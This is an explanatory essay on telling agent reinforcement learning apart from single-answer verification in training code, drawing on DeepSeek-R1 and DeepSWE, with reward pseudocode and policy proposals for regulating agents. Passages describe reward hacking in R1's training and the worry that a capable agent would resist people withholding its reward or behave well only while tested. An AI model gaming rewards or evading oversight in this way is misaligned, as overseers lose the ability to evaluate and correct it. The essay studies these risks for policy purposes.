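# Whole-Trajectory Outcome Rewards and Single-Answer Verification as Signs of Agent Training

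## Tool training, agent training and what an inspector would look for

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use it in two main ways. In single-answer verification, the model writes one response to one prompt, such as a competition mathematics problem, and a program checks the final answer or runs the submitted code. In training with a whole-trajectory outcome reward, the model works through many turns, calling tools and reading the results, and receives one reward at the end for the state or answer it reached, such as a repaired program.

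Rewarding a model for a single verified answer looks like training for a tool, which answers or computes on request. Rewarding it for the outcome of a whole trajectory looks like training for an agent, which pursues a goal through a series of actions it chooses. The difference matters to people who want governments to permit AI tools and restrict autonomous agents. Such a rule would need inspectors, and an inspector with access to a developer's training code might hope to tell the two apart by reading the part that assigns rewards. Whether this would work depends on how developers build their training recipes.

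### Why anyone wants the distinction

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew the distinction between tools and agents in 2011, before today's language models existed, using Google Maps as his example. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes a later statement of it by Karnofsky. Both kinds of program first calculate which action would score best on some measure. A tool then shows the result to a person, who can use or ignore it, while an agent carries out the action.

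Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, based a policy on a richer version of the idea. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that AI is most dangerous when it combines three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). People have all three, so a machine with all three could replace them entirely, and one that could also improve its own design might escape human control. Aguirre thinks that systems lacking one of the properties remain manageable. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is expert but narrow. GPT-4 is general, but Aguirre does not count it as strongly autonomous.

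Aguirre's plan places its outright ban on computation. No model could exceed 10²⁷ operations in training or 10²⁰ operations per second in use unless an international agreement lifted the cap. Below the cap, a developer who combines the three properties would need approval before training and would face strict liability, meaning responsibility for harm without proof of fault. Aguirre hopes this will deter companies from combining the properties. Developers could qualify for "safe harbours", with only ordinary liability, by showing that a system is weak, narrow or passive.

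Aguirre's definition of "passive" matters a good deal for an inspector. It covers AI that, "even under modest modification", has little ability to act or carry out long, complicated tasks without a person directly involved and in control. Strong autonomy includes systems that someone could easily adapt to many-step tasks. Both definitions concern what a system can do and don't mention how it was trained. Chapter 4 of the essay's web edition even lists "competent but narrow and controllable agents" among its examples of tool AI. Training comes up in a footnote, where Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous, and suggests training "myopic" models with weakened planning ability as one way around this.

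*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science* a year earlier, comes closer to proposing a rule about training. It would forbid developers to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and would strictly control the resources needed to build them. The host of the Center for AI Policy podcast, interviewing the Berkeley computer scientist Michael Cohen in September 2024, summarised the proposal's definition of such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. The worry is that a reinforcement-learning agent selects actions for the reward they bring, so a sufficiently capable one has an incentive to stop people from being able to withhold that reward. Tests will probably not reveal this, because an agent able to recognise a test can behave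 well until the test is over, and nobody can safely offer the agent a real chance to escape.

Cohen does not conclude from the definition alone that such agents would do harm. Some might be "magnificent", but nobody yet knows how to build those reliably. In the interview, Cohen called long-horizon reinforcement learning the central example of the category in current research. Cohen also proposed that regulators estimate the resources and "training regime" a dangerous agent would require, and suggested exempting systems that purely imitate people.

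John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, briefly mentioned the narrowest version of the idea in his talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (Schulman, 2023). Among other people's suggestions, he listed avoiding certain types of training, such as long-horizon reinforcement learning. He first called such training "likely to be dangerous", then softened this to "possibly dangerous, not necessarily dangerous". He considered all the existing suggestions flawed and proposed instead a model that asks for informed human approval before any consequential action. Still, of the suggestions, avoiding certain types of training is the one that could be checked most directly in training code.

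One objection is that tools will not stay tools, and Gwern gives an economic and a technical reason for this. The economic reason is that customers want the job done rather than advice about it, and a person who must approve each step becomes a bottleneck. If human review takes up half the time of a trading decision, no improvement in the software can more than double the speed. The technical reason is that a system that can choose which data to examine, how long to compute and which outside resources to consult will learn and infer better than one that cannot. An agent can also decline to act, so in principle it can match any tool, given enough experience to learn when acting is useless. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, applies the point to language models, arguing that they tend to behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. If that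 is right, a developer could reward only checked answers and still end up with an agent.

### Prompt, response, grader, reward, update

In the simplest training loop, a prompt sets the task. The model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution determined by its weights. A grader, which may be a few lines of code or another model, gives the response a numerical score called the reward. An update then changes the weights.

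The oldest recipe for the update, REINFORCE, moves the weights in the direction

(R − b) · ∇ log π(a | s₀),

where s₀ is the prompt, a the response, R its reward, and π(a | s₀) the probability that the model gives to that response. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction of change in the weights that would raise this probability fastest. The baseline b is a reference score: responses that beat it become more likely and responses that fall short become less so. Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and succeeds twice, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The average is 0.25. If the average serves as the baseline, as it does in the widely used algorithm GRPO, each correct response carries a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Every token in a response shares the same weight, including those in a false start that the model later corrected.

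Agent training adds more components to the training loop. A program called the harness offers the model tools, executes its calls, returns the results and determines when the attempt ends. The environment consists of the tasks, the harness, the grader and any files or websites the model acts on. A turn is one output from the model followed by a reply from the environment. An episode is the whole attempt, and the trajectory is the record of everything the model wrote and everything that came back. The update formula can stay the same, with the trajectory in place of the response and a loss mask to exclude text the model did not write. An inspector who reads only the line that computes the update may therefore find the same line in both kinds of training.

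### One step or many

Theorists draw the contrast more sharply. They define a decision process by its states, its actions, its rewards and the rules for moving from one state to the next. Its horizon, T, is the number of decisions it contains. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than five hundred works, compares two such processes.

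| | One-step problem | Agentic process |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | T = 1 | T > 1 |
| What the model sees | The prompt, which is the whole state | An observation oₜ, which may omit part of the state sₜ |
| Actions | Text | Text, and actions that query tools or change the environment |
| What follows an action | The episode ends | A new state, which depends on sₜ and the action aₜ and may involve chance |
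| Reward | One number, r(a) | R(sₜ, aₜ): a task reward on completion, optional rewards for progress, otherwise zero |
| Quantity to maximise | Expected r(a) | Expected sum of γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ) |

The second column describes a partially observed process. A model working with a database receives only the results of its queries, and a web page may have changed since the model last loaded it. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward fifty steps away counts for about 60 per cent as much as an immediate one.

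Zhang and colleagues labelled the one-step column as preference-based fine-tuning, in which the reward reflects which responses people, or models standing in for people, prefer. Applying the column to checked mathematics answers is an extension. The survey partly supports this, since it includes rule-based verifiers as a possible source of the reward and cites DeepSeek-R1, a model whose developers trained it on such answers. However, the same passage attributes the score to a preference model. The extension seems fair structurally, because a mathematics problem has one prompt and one response, after which the episode ends and the model receives a single number as its reward.

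However, single-answer training has one step only if a step means a whole response. Chenchen Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit-assignment methods, models the same training as a long process in which each token is an action and the state is the prompt plus everything written so far. DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, so a response there could count as one step or about 23,000. For agent training, the survey treats a whole turn as the action. A rule that forbade "multi-step" reinforcement learning without defining a step would cover nearly everything, so the useful count is the number of turns.

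The number of turns also separates typical cases better than token count does. Chenchen Zhang's figures put competition mathematics at one turn and 10,000 to 30,000 tokens or more. Agentic tasks in simulated households and shops take 5 to 20 turns but only 5,000 to 30,000 tokens. Software repair takes from 20 to over 100 turns and from 100,000 to over 500,000 tokens. A token threshold would therefore put some mathematics training above some agent training. The survey describes its contrasts between the two kinds of training as "tendencies, not defining binaries", which is a reason for caution about writing them into a rule.

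### Three candidate signatures

A signature here is a feature of training code that an inspector uses to infer which kind of training took place. The formal contrast suggests three signatures.

The most obvious thing to look for is the episode horizon, the number of turns an episode may last. The harness has to stop somewhere, so an inspector can look for the limit. In the same Center for AI Policy interview, Cohen described a design for a boxed, "myopic" agent that cares only about reward within the current episode and therefore has no incentive to influence anything afterwards. Cohen's worry was not quite about the episode's length. The optimization horizon, which is how far ahead the reward that trains an action reaches, can be shorter than the episode if the code rewards each turn only for its immediate result. An inspector who finds a limit of fifty turns therefore knows how long the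 model may act, but still has to find out how far ahead it was trained to look.

Credit assignment means deciding how much of a final reward each token, step or turn receives. The unit that receives the credit may be a better sign of agent training than the presence of a credit assignment method, since many such methods were not designed for agents. Of the 56 core methods that Chenchen Zhang catalogued, 21 belong to single-response reasoning, 31 to agentic or mixed settings and 4 to groups of agents. Code that divides a reward among turns might point to agent training, because a long episode gives more reason to ask which action mattered. Its absence would prove little, because the simplest algorithms give every token the same credit in both single-response and agent training.

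The two surveys differ on intermediate checks, which test something that happens before the episode ends. Zhang and colleagues' formal scheme includes rewards for progress in agent training but allows no intermediate feedback in the one-step problem. Chenchen Zhang finds step-by-step checking best established in mathematics, where a grader can often tell whether a line of algebra follows from the last, and says it is rarely possible in agent work, where the value of a search query depends on what the search returns. An inspector who treated step rewards as a sign of agent training could easily mistake a mathematics tutor for an agent.

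A reliable signature of agent training produces few false alarms, where inspectors flag a run that trained the model only to answer, and few misses, where they pass a run that trained it to act. Suppose inspectors examine a hundred training runs, ten of which are agent training, using a signature that catches nine of the ten but also flags one in ten of the rest. Half of the eighteen flagged runs would be false alarms. Cohen expects false positives under the *Science* proposal and accepts them as a consequence of acting before the theory is ready. Misses are the harder problem, because developers who want to evade a ban can edit their code. If a programmer could remove the signature in an afternoon without changing what the model learns, inspectors would mainly catch developers who were not hiding anything.

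Inspectors would also need to know that the code they are shown is the code that ran. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the checking of declared work into two jobs, confirming that a model came from the process its developer declared and confirming that the declared models, data and code have the required properties. Reading reward code belongs to the second job and is of little use without the first, since a developer could show one grader and run another. For this, Aguirre's plan relies on "attested training", in which the hardware produces cryptographic proof of the code, data and computation that went into a model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates partially re-running workloads and analysing their code as likely to be effective for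 telling what a data centre is doing.

Even perfect verification may confirm the wrong thing because, as Baker and colleagues point out, someone still has to show that a technical rule serves the policy behind it. For tools and agents, the gap between rule and policy comes from two questions that are easy to confuse: whether the training rewarded the model for multi-step action, and whether the resulting model can act as an agent. The suggestion that Schulman mentioned concerns the first question, and Aguirre's safe harbour concerns the second. The *Science* proposal involves both, since it singles out a kind of design and also depends on how capable the result would be.

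A system's training for multi-step action does not always match its ability to perform it. Gwern observed that GPT-3, which learned only to predict text, could play the part of an agent well because the text it learned from is full of people pursuing goals. Chenchen Zhang cites experiments in which training rewarded multi-step action but produced poor agents. The models received only a reward for the whole episode and fell into an "echo trap" of safe, repetitive behaviour. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, would not base regulation on training at all, because much of an agent's ability to reason comes from computation at the time of use. Osogami's rule would limit how many actions a system may take in a row without a person, and would extend the limit only as shorter sequences prove safe. An inspector applying that rule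 would need to examine running systems. Reward code is almost enough by itself to establish whether a system was trained for multi-step action, but it is evidence of the system's ability only to the extent that such training predicts it.

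## Math and contest code: rewarding one checked answer

The clearest published case of single-answer verification is *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), in which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek described two models in January 2025. R1-Zero learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without worked solutions to imitate. R1 combined reinforcement learning with other training stages that made its answers easier to read and more useful in conversation. A peer-reviewed version by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, appeared in *Nature* that September. One of its reviewers, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, said in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that it is very hard to evaluate whether AI systems pose risks unless their developers share this much of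 the process.

### What the grader checks

DeepSeek started from a model that had only learned to predict text, mostly from web pages and e-books. It assembled questions in mathematics, programming, science and logic whose answers a program could check. The 26,000 mathematics questions ranged from regional contests to international olympiads, but DeepSeek left out proofs because it is hard to tell whether a proof is correct.

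The prompt was a short template with instructions to write the reasoning between one pair of tags and the answer between another. The grader added two rewards with equal weight. The accuracy reward was 1 if the final answer matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The format reward was for putting the reasoning inside the tags. Neither reward depended on whether the reasoning was sound.

In pseudocode, the accuracy reward for a mathematics problem comes to a few lines:

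```
function grade_math(response, reference):
    answer = last_marked_answer(response)
    if answer is missing:
        return 0
    if equivalent(answer, reference):
        return 1
    return 0
```

The hard part is deciding when two answers are equivalent. A beginner's example from Prime Intellect, a company that hosts a public hub for training environments, compares the model's answer with the reference as strings, after trimming spaces at the ends. Under that test, a model that wrote "1/2" would get no reward if the reference was "0.5". DeepSeek used sympy, a program for algebra, to compare expressions when it selected correct solutions for R1's first round of fine-tuning. The *Hunyuan-A13B Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Tencent, describes a small language model that compares the final answer with the reference and returns 1 or 0.

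A neural network in the grader is not a sign of agent training. For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek avoided reward models that score a response without a reference answer, because a model in large-scale training learns to exploit the reward model's flaws (reward hacking). But it found that language models were robust graders when they had a known answer to compare against, at least where the answer was short and definite.

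The pseudocode scores an answer the same way however the model arrived at it, even after fifty rounds of web searches. To classify a run, an inspector therefore has to read the code that produced the response as well as the code that scored it. For R1-Zero, the code that produces responses is simple. It sends a question to the model, collects the responses and passes them to the grader.

Contest programming needs a longer grader, because the answer is a program and two correct programs may have hardly a line in common. The grader has to run it:

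```
function grade_contest(response, hidden_tests):
    program = last_code_block(response)
    executable = compile(program)
    if compilation failed:
        return 0
    for each (input, expected_output) in hidden_tests:
        output = run_in_sandbox(executable, input, time_limit)
        if output does not match expected_output:
            return 0
    return 1
```

A sandbox is an isolated environment where a faulty or malicious program can do no damage. The tests are hidden so that the model cannot write a program that merely prints the expected outputs, and the time limit rules out solutions that are correct but too slow. DeepSeek used about 17,000 contest problems of this type.

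The official tests were not public for 5,151 problems from the contest site Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, so DeepSeek had an earlier model write programs that generated test inputs. DeepSeek used correct human submissions to remove invalid tests, then kept the tests that exposed faults in incorrect submissions.

Some graders give partial credit. In *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026), a program that passes every test earns 1, and any other program earns the fraction of the first ten tests that it passes. All the tests run after the model has finished writing the program, so the partial credit does not reward progress during an episode.

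### From scores to updates

DeepSeek converted these scores into updates with an algorithm called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which it had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question, the model writes a group of G responses, o₁ to o_G, which receive the rewards r₁ to r_G. The advantage of response i, meaning the weight it carries in the update, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G).

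The mean being subtracted is the baseline described in the previous section. Dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary, is an additional step.

Suppose the model answers a question four times and only the first answer is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25. The squared differences from the mean are 0.5625 for the correct answer and 0.0625 for each of the others. Their average is 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.433. The correct answer's advantage is 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer's is −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. GRPO applies an answer's advantage to every token in it, so each token of a 10,000-token correct solution has a weight of about 1.73.

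Software packages compute the standard deviation slightly differently. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* uses the sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of squares by three instead of four in this example. The standard deviation is then 0.5, and the advantages are 1.5 and −0.5.

When rewards are 1 or 0 and a fraction p of the responses is correct, the formula gives each correct response an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each wrong one −√(p/(1 − p)). A single success in sixteen attempts therefore has an advantage of about 3.87, more than twice that of a single success in four. If all the attempts succeed or all of them fail, every reward equals the mean and the group contributes nothing to learning, so developers look for questions that the model sometimes gets right. Hunyuan-A13B's developers, for instance, selected questions on which their model's performance was unstable.

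An inspector can learn little from the size of the reward. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes training with +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, but after subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, the advantages are the same as with 1 and 0. Similarly, once all the responses to a question use the right tags, the format reward no longer affects the advantages, because it raises every score and the mean by the same amount.

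The complete update increases the average, over the group, of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β·D_KL.

ρᵢ is the probability of response oᵢ under the current model divided by its probability under the version that generated it. The clip function holds this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so there is no gain from making a successful response more likely beyond the upper limit. In R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek set ε to 10, a loose limit that lets a response become eleven times as likely before the cap applies. D_KL measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy of itself, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized.

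Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the main alternative to GRPO, usually assigns credit more finely by training a second model to predict, from a partly written response, how much reward is still to come. DeepSeek considered this a poor fit for long reasoning because a model may later revise or contradict what it wrote at the start. PPO was already common in training ordinary chatbots, so finding it in a developer's code does not indicate that the developer is training an agent.

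### What the training produced

Each step of R1-Zero's training graded 512 responses, 16 to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million over 10,400 steps. Training took around 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 processors. DeepSeek put the cost at $202,000, not counting the model it started from.

Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, well above the average human competitor's score. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7 per cent. On the hardest level of MATH, a standard set of competition problems, accuracy rose from about 55 to 90 per cent. These figures are now dated. By September 2026, *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) had presented a recipe for gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) had presented one for programming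 contests.

As R1-Zero learned to check its work and try other approaches, words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent in its responses. DeepSeek presented this as behaviour that the model developed by itself, given only the right incentives, and none of the rewards were specifically for checking. But the sharpest increase in "wait" came after step 8,000, and at step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. Accuracy and length both jumped at that point, so at least some of the change came from the new limit. DeepSeek also acknowledged that the starting model had probably seen a good deal of written reasoning in its original training text.

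R1-Zero's responses were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. To make R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the starting model on a few thousand readable examples, then applied reinforcement learning with an extra reward for the proportion of words in the right language. It next fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples and finished with 1,700 more steps of reinforcement learning. It used reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness only in the last 400 steps, because longer training with them led to reward hacking, with the helpfulness score continuing to rise while performance on Codeforces problems fell. The finished R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME and outperformed 96.3 per cent of human participants on Codeforces.

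R1 is therefore not quite a pure example of single-answer verification, since some of its rewards came from learned preferences. The unit of training was still one response to one prompt. The fine-tuning examples averaged 1.0 rounds of conversation, and DeepSeek warned that this might limit R1 in longer exchanges. Guo and colleagues state that R1 "cannot make use of tools, such as search engines and calculators".

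### Code that runs after the answer

An inspector who took code execution as a sign of agent training would flag R1-Zero, because its contest grader compiles and runs programs. The inspector would see an even stronger reason to flag Hunyuan-A13B, whose developers built a sandbox that supports 36 programming languages and more than 1,000 simultaneous runs on a cluster of machines, with restricted access to files and networks. The sandbox supplied rewards for a stage of training in mathematics, code, logic and science, but on an inventory of a company's equipment it would look much like a system for training coding agents.

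A better test is where the program's output goes. In single-answer verification, it goes to the reward calculation after the model has finished writing. In agent training, the harness adds the output to the model's context and prompts it for another turn, so the model can read an error message and try again. DeepSeek's software generated responses in one module and kept the code executor, answer matcher and format checker in another. An inspector could trace the executor's result through the code and confirm that it never returned to the model within the same attempt.

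The subject of a task is no better a sign of agent training than the presence of a sandbox. R1's training data included 8,000 bug-fixing problems from real projects on GitHub, each with a description of the bug, the faulty code and a set of failing tests. These are software engineering tasks, and the tests resemble those that graders run at the end of an agent's episode in a repository. But R1 could not open files or run the tests itself, so it had to work out the fix from the text it was given.

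The difference between a contest grader and an agent environment is easy to see in code, but it is also easy to remove. If a loop returned the output of a failed run to the model and allowed a second attempt, the grader's sandbox would become part of an agent's environment. DeepSeek wrote that an environment for training tool use was "not hard to build" and expected the next version to have one. It said that reinforcement learning on software engineering was held back mainly by the time each evaluation took. An inspector who correctly passed R1's training would therefore have learned little about DeepSeek's next run.

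### Long answers, one turn

Length in tokens does not distinguish single-answer training from agent training. Late in training, an R1-Zero response could run to 65,536 tokens and still count as one turn. R1's responses grew with the difficulty of the problem, from fewer than 100 tokens for 1 + 1 to an average of 8,793 on problems from 2024 mathematics competitions and more than 18,000 on the hardest of them. Chenchen Zhang cites software-repair agents that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per episode, or roughly 2,000 tokens per turn. One of R1's longest answers could therefore be nine times as long as these agents' average turn.

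Response length also changes during a run while the training code stays the same. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, the median response from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, grew from 521 to 3,917 tokens during training on mathematics problems, while the share of responses without a valid final answer fell from 40.8 to 2.7 per cent. A rule that classified runs by whether their median response exceeded 1,000 tokens would have classified this run differently at the start and end of training.

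Counting turns avoids this problem but is open to a reasonable objection. If regulators worry about long-term planning, a reward applied across 65,000 tokens of checking, backtracking and trying alternatives may train some of what they fear. DeepSeek concedes in its safety statement that stronger reasoning could make a model's dangerous plans more feasible to carry out. However, during training R1-Zero never changed anything outside its own text or had to handle an unexpected result from a tool. The reward therefore gave it no practice in these central parts of acting as an agent, though the resulting model might still be useful as an agent's planner.

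### The same reward in 2026

Developers still train models this way. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (May 2026) describes a small model whose reinforcement learning concentrated on mathematics, code, other reasoning with checkable answers, and following instructions. In the reasoning stages, the reward depends on the final answer or program the model produces. The developers included no stage devoted to multi-turn agent training and expected the model to lag on tests of tool use as a result.

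The training methods around the reward have changed more than the reward itself. In the stages with checkable answers, ZAYA1's developers replaced GRPO's division by the standard deviation with another scaling method, MaxRL, and added a length-related reward. They also included prompts that train the model to produce one combined solution, as part of a procedure that uses more computation on a problem when the model is in use. The combined solution receives the ordinary reward for a correct answer, so a procedure that calls the model several times can benefit from training in which each reward covers a single response.

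The code that assigns rewards also doesn't show all of ZAYA1's training. Before reinforcement learning, its developers fine-tuned it on some records of agents using tools and working on software, and the model could have learned some agent behavior by imitating them.

In other recipes, single-answer training is an early stage. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (July 2026) describes a compact model that went through reinforcement learning for reasoning and then a separate stage of reinforcement learning for agents. Over three rounds of fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning, agent data rose from 5.7 to 68.9 per cent of the text the model learned to reproduce. An inspector who saw only the reasoning stage would miss the later agent training.

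## Repository repair: rewarding a whole episode by its tests

DeepSeek trained R1 on bugs from GitHub projects, but R1 could not open files or run tests. In July 2025, the cloud company Together AI and the Berkeley research group Agentica released a model that had learned the same kind of work and could do both. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes how they started from Qwen3-32B, an open model that already reasoned before answering, and trained it for six days on 64 Nvidia H100 processors using only reinforcement learning. They published the tasks, training code and logs, so anyone can see how a whole-trajectory outcome reward is implemented.

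### Bugs with tests attached

The tasks came from *R2E-Gym*, a collection that Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) built from the history of Python projects. They looked for commits (saved changes to a project's code) that fixed something, then recreated the project as it stood just before each fix. They stored each version in a Docker image, a snapshot from which a computer can start an isolated container with the right files and supporting software. They then had a language model write a bug report from the commit and the output of the failing tests, and instructed it not to reveal the solution.

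The full collection has more than 8,100 tasks. DeepSWE's developers used about 4,500, leaving out projects that also appear in the benchmark they planned to report. Jain and colleagues kept only commits that changed at most five files and 100 lines, not counting tests. Because the fixes are small, most of the difficulty is probably in finding the right lines to change.

Two kinds of test determine the reward. A fail-to-pass test fails on the faulty version and passes on the version a human developer fixed, so it checks whether the bug is gone. A pass-to-pass test passes on both versions and checks that the rest of the software still works. Without pass-to-pass tests, a model could earn the reward with a patch (a set of edits to the code) that repaired one feature by breaking another.

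DeepSWE's grader runs a selection of both kinds of test after the model has finished. The reward is 1 if every selected test passes within five minutes, and 0 otherwise. The official benchmark allows thirty minutes, but the developers shortened the limit to speed up training. They gave no reward for steps along the way, such as finding the right file.

### From issue to patch

The model had four tools. One ran shell commands, one searched a file or folder for a term, and one viewed and edited files. The fourth, called finish, submitted the work and ended the episode.

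A sample bug report in *R2E-Gym* concerns Pillow, a library for handling images. To make a thumbnail of a JPEG, Pillow should call `draft()`, which prepares a smaller version of the image, before it calls `load()`. The faulty code calls `load()` first, so Pillow loads the full-size image and `draft()` returns nothing.

The harness starts a container holding the faulty version of Pillow and gives the model the report. The model searches for the thumbnail function, and the harness returns the matching lines. The model then opens the file and reasons at some length about why the order of the two calls matters. Next it writes a short script that reproduces the fault, runs it, and sees the failure. It moves the `load()` call below the `draft()` call and runs the script again. To be safe, it tries an image in another format and runs Pillow's existing thumbnail tests. One test fails because the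 edit has skipped loading for images that are already small enough. The model corrects this, reruns the tests and calls finish. The grader runs its own tests only after this, and returns a 1 or a 0.

The model chose each of these actions after seeing the result of the previous one, and its edits changed what later commands would return. R1-Zero's training involved neither feedback between actions nor an environment that the model could change.

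The program that runs such episodes belongs to Agentica's training library, rLLM. rLLM's *Agent Execution Engine* prints its source code, which reduces to something like this:

```
function run_episode(task, model):
    container = start_container(task.image)
    record = [task.report]
    for step in 1 to max_steps:
        action = model(record)
        add action to record with mask 1
        if action is "finish":
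            return record, grade(container, task.tests)
        result = container.execute(action)
        add result to record with mask 0
        if context is full or time is up:
            break
    set every mask in record to 0
    return record, no reward

function grade(container, tests):
    run tests in container, for at most 5 minutes
    if all tests passed in time:
        return 1
    return 0
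```

### Which words the reward trains

The masks in this code are needed because the record of an episode mixes the model's reasoning and commands with file contents, search results and error messages from the container. Suppose the model writes a 30-token command and the test run prints 3,000 tokens of output. If the update treated all of these tokens alike, 99 per cent of its weight would go towards training the model to imitate test logs.

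The loss mask prevents this. It assigns 1 to each token the model wrote and 0 to each token that came from a tool, and the update multiplies each token's contribution by that value. The model still reads the tool output when it decides what to do next. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, calls the mask non-negotiable because without it the training reinforces "text the model never chose".

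The rest of the update resembles R1-Zero's. DeepSWE's developers used a modified GRPO in which the model attempts each task eight times. They dropped the division by the standard deviation and compared each attempt with the average of the other seven:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (sum of the other rewards) / 7.

If two of the eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86, and each failure has 0 − 2/7, or about −0.29. Ignoring the clipping described earlier, the update then increases

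(1/L) · Σₜ mₜ ρₜ Aᵢ

for each attempt, where mₜ is the mask of token t, ρₜ is the same probability ratio as in R1-Zero's update, here computed for each token, and L is a fixed maximum length.

As in R1-Zero's training, a single advantage applies to the whole attempt. In the Pillow example, the first search, the mistaken edit and its correction would all have a weight of 0.86. rLLM's *RL Algorithms for Agents* confirms that DeepSWE's training gave each full trajectory a single reward and computed the loss only over the model's own tokens. The optimization horizon is therefore the whole episode, and the reward applies to the first action without discounting.

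The engine's settings include a discount factor with a default value of 0.2, but the engine returns discounted values only in a mode that treats each step as a separate example. It leaves them out in the mode that returns one masked record per episode. An inspector who missed this could easily conclude that the model was trained to look barely past its next action, since a factor of 0.2 would reduce a reward ten steps away to about one ten-millionth of its value.

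### Evidence of an episode, inside and outside the grader

Five features of DeepSWE's code show that training used multi-turn episodes. Almost all of the evidence is outside the grader.

| Feature | Where it is | In the grader? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool definitions | Agent and environment code | No |
| Step cap | A setting of the episode loop | No |
| Finish action | A tool that makes the environment end the loop | No |
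| Container for each attempt | The environment starts it, and the grader later runs tests in it | Partly |
| Masked tool output | The episode loop writes the mask, and the update applies it | No |

The grader contains the tests, the time limit and the rule for returning 1 or 0. The same grader could score a patch that a model wrote in a single response.

The container is the one partial exception. The reward function in Jain and colleagues' published code takes no patch as input and runs the tests on the container as it stands, which suggests that something has already edited files there. This is weak evidence, since a program could also copy a patch from a single response into the container before calling the function. PSRL's *SWE Agentic RL*, a 2026 recipe for the same kind of training, doesn't provide this clue because it grades in a fresh container, separate from the one the agent worked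 in.

An inspector also wouldn't find the tool definitions in the training code for PSRL's recipe and would have to look in another package. The recipe treats the harness, a separate program called mini-SWE-agent, as a black box that requests text from the model as it would from any online service.

The script that launches training gives little evidence of how an agent is trained. The one in rLLM's *DeepSWE Software Engineering Agent Example* has about thirty lines and no reward logic. It names the agent class SWEAgent, the environment SWEEnv and the R2E-Gym dataset. rLLM's equivalent script for mathematics names a MathAgent and a SingleTurnEnvironment. These names are helpful when developers are honest, but anyone can change them.

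The step cap is more informative than a label if the inspector takes it from the configuration of the training run itself. The engine's default is 5 steps, the example in the *R2E-Gym* code uses 40, and Together AI evaluated DeepSWE with a limit of 100. Any of these may differ from the cap used in training.

The masks would be the hardest feature to do without, because removing them would train the model on its tools' output. A developer could still disguise the code that builds them. In an agent's record, the mask alternates between blocks of ones for tokens the model wrote and blocks of zeros for tool output, so the number of blocks of ones is roughly the number of turns. The record of a single-answer attempt has only one block of model-written tokens.

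These features show that episodes took place, but they do not prove that a reward trained the model. Jain and colleagues first used the same containers, tools and tests to collect 3,321 successful episodes from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they then trained smaller models to imitate. They used the tests only to choose which episodes to keep. To distinguish this from DeepSWE's training, an inspector would have to trace the grader's test result and see whether it is used to compute an advantage in an update.

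### Episodes that never submitted

Some episodes end before the model calls `finish` because it fills its context (the amount of text it can take in at once), reaches the step cap, or spends more than 20 minutes generating text. DeepSWE's developers excluded these episodes from training, even if the unfinished patch would have passed every test. They called this compact filtering. It extends a technique from DAPO, an earlier method that excluded responses that ran past the maximum length.

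Compact filtering excludes an episode by setting its whole mask to 0, so training neither reinforces nor discourages any of the episode's tokens. The engine also skips the final reward calculation. A reward of 0, by contrast, would make everything the model did in that episode less likely whenever another attempt at the same task succeeded.

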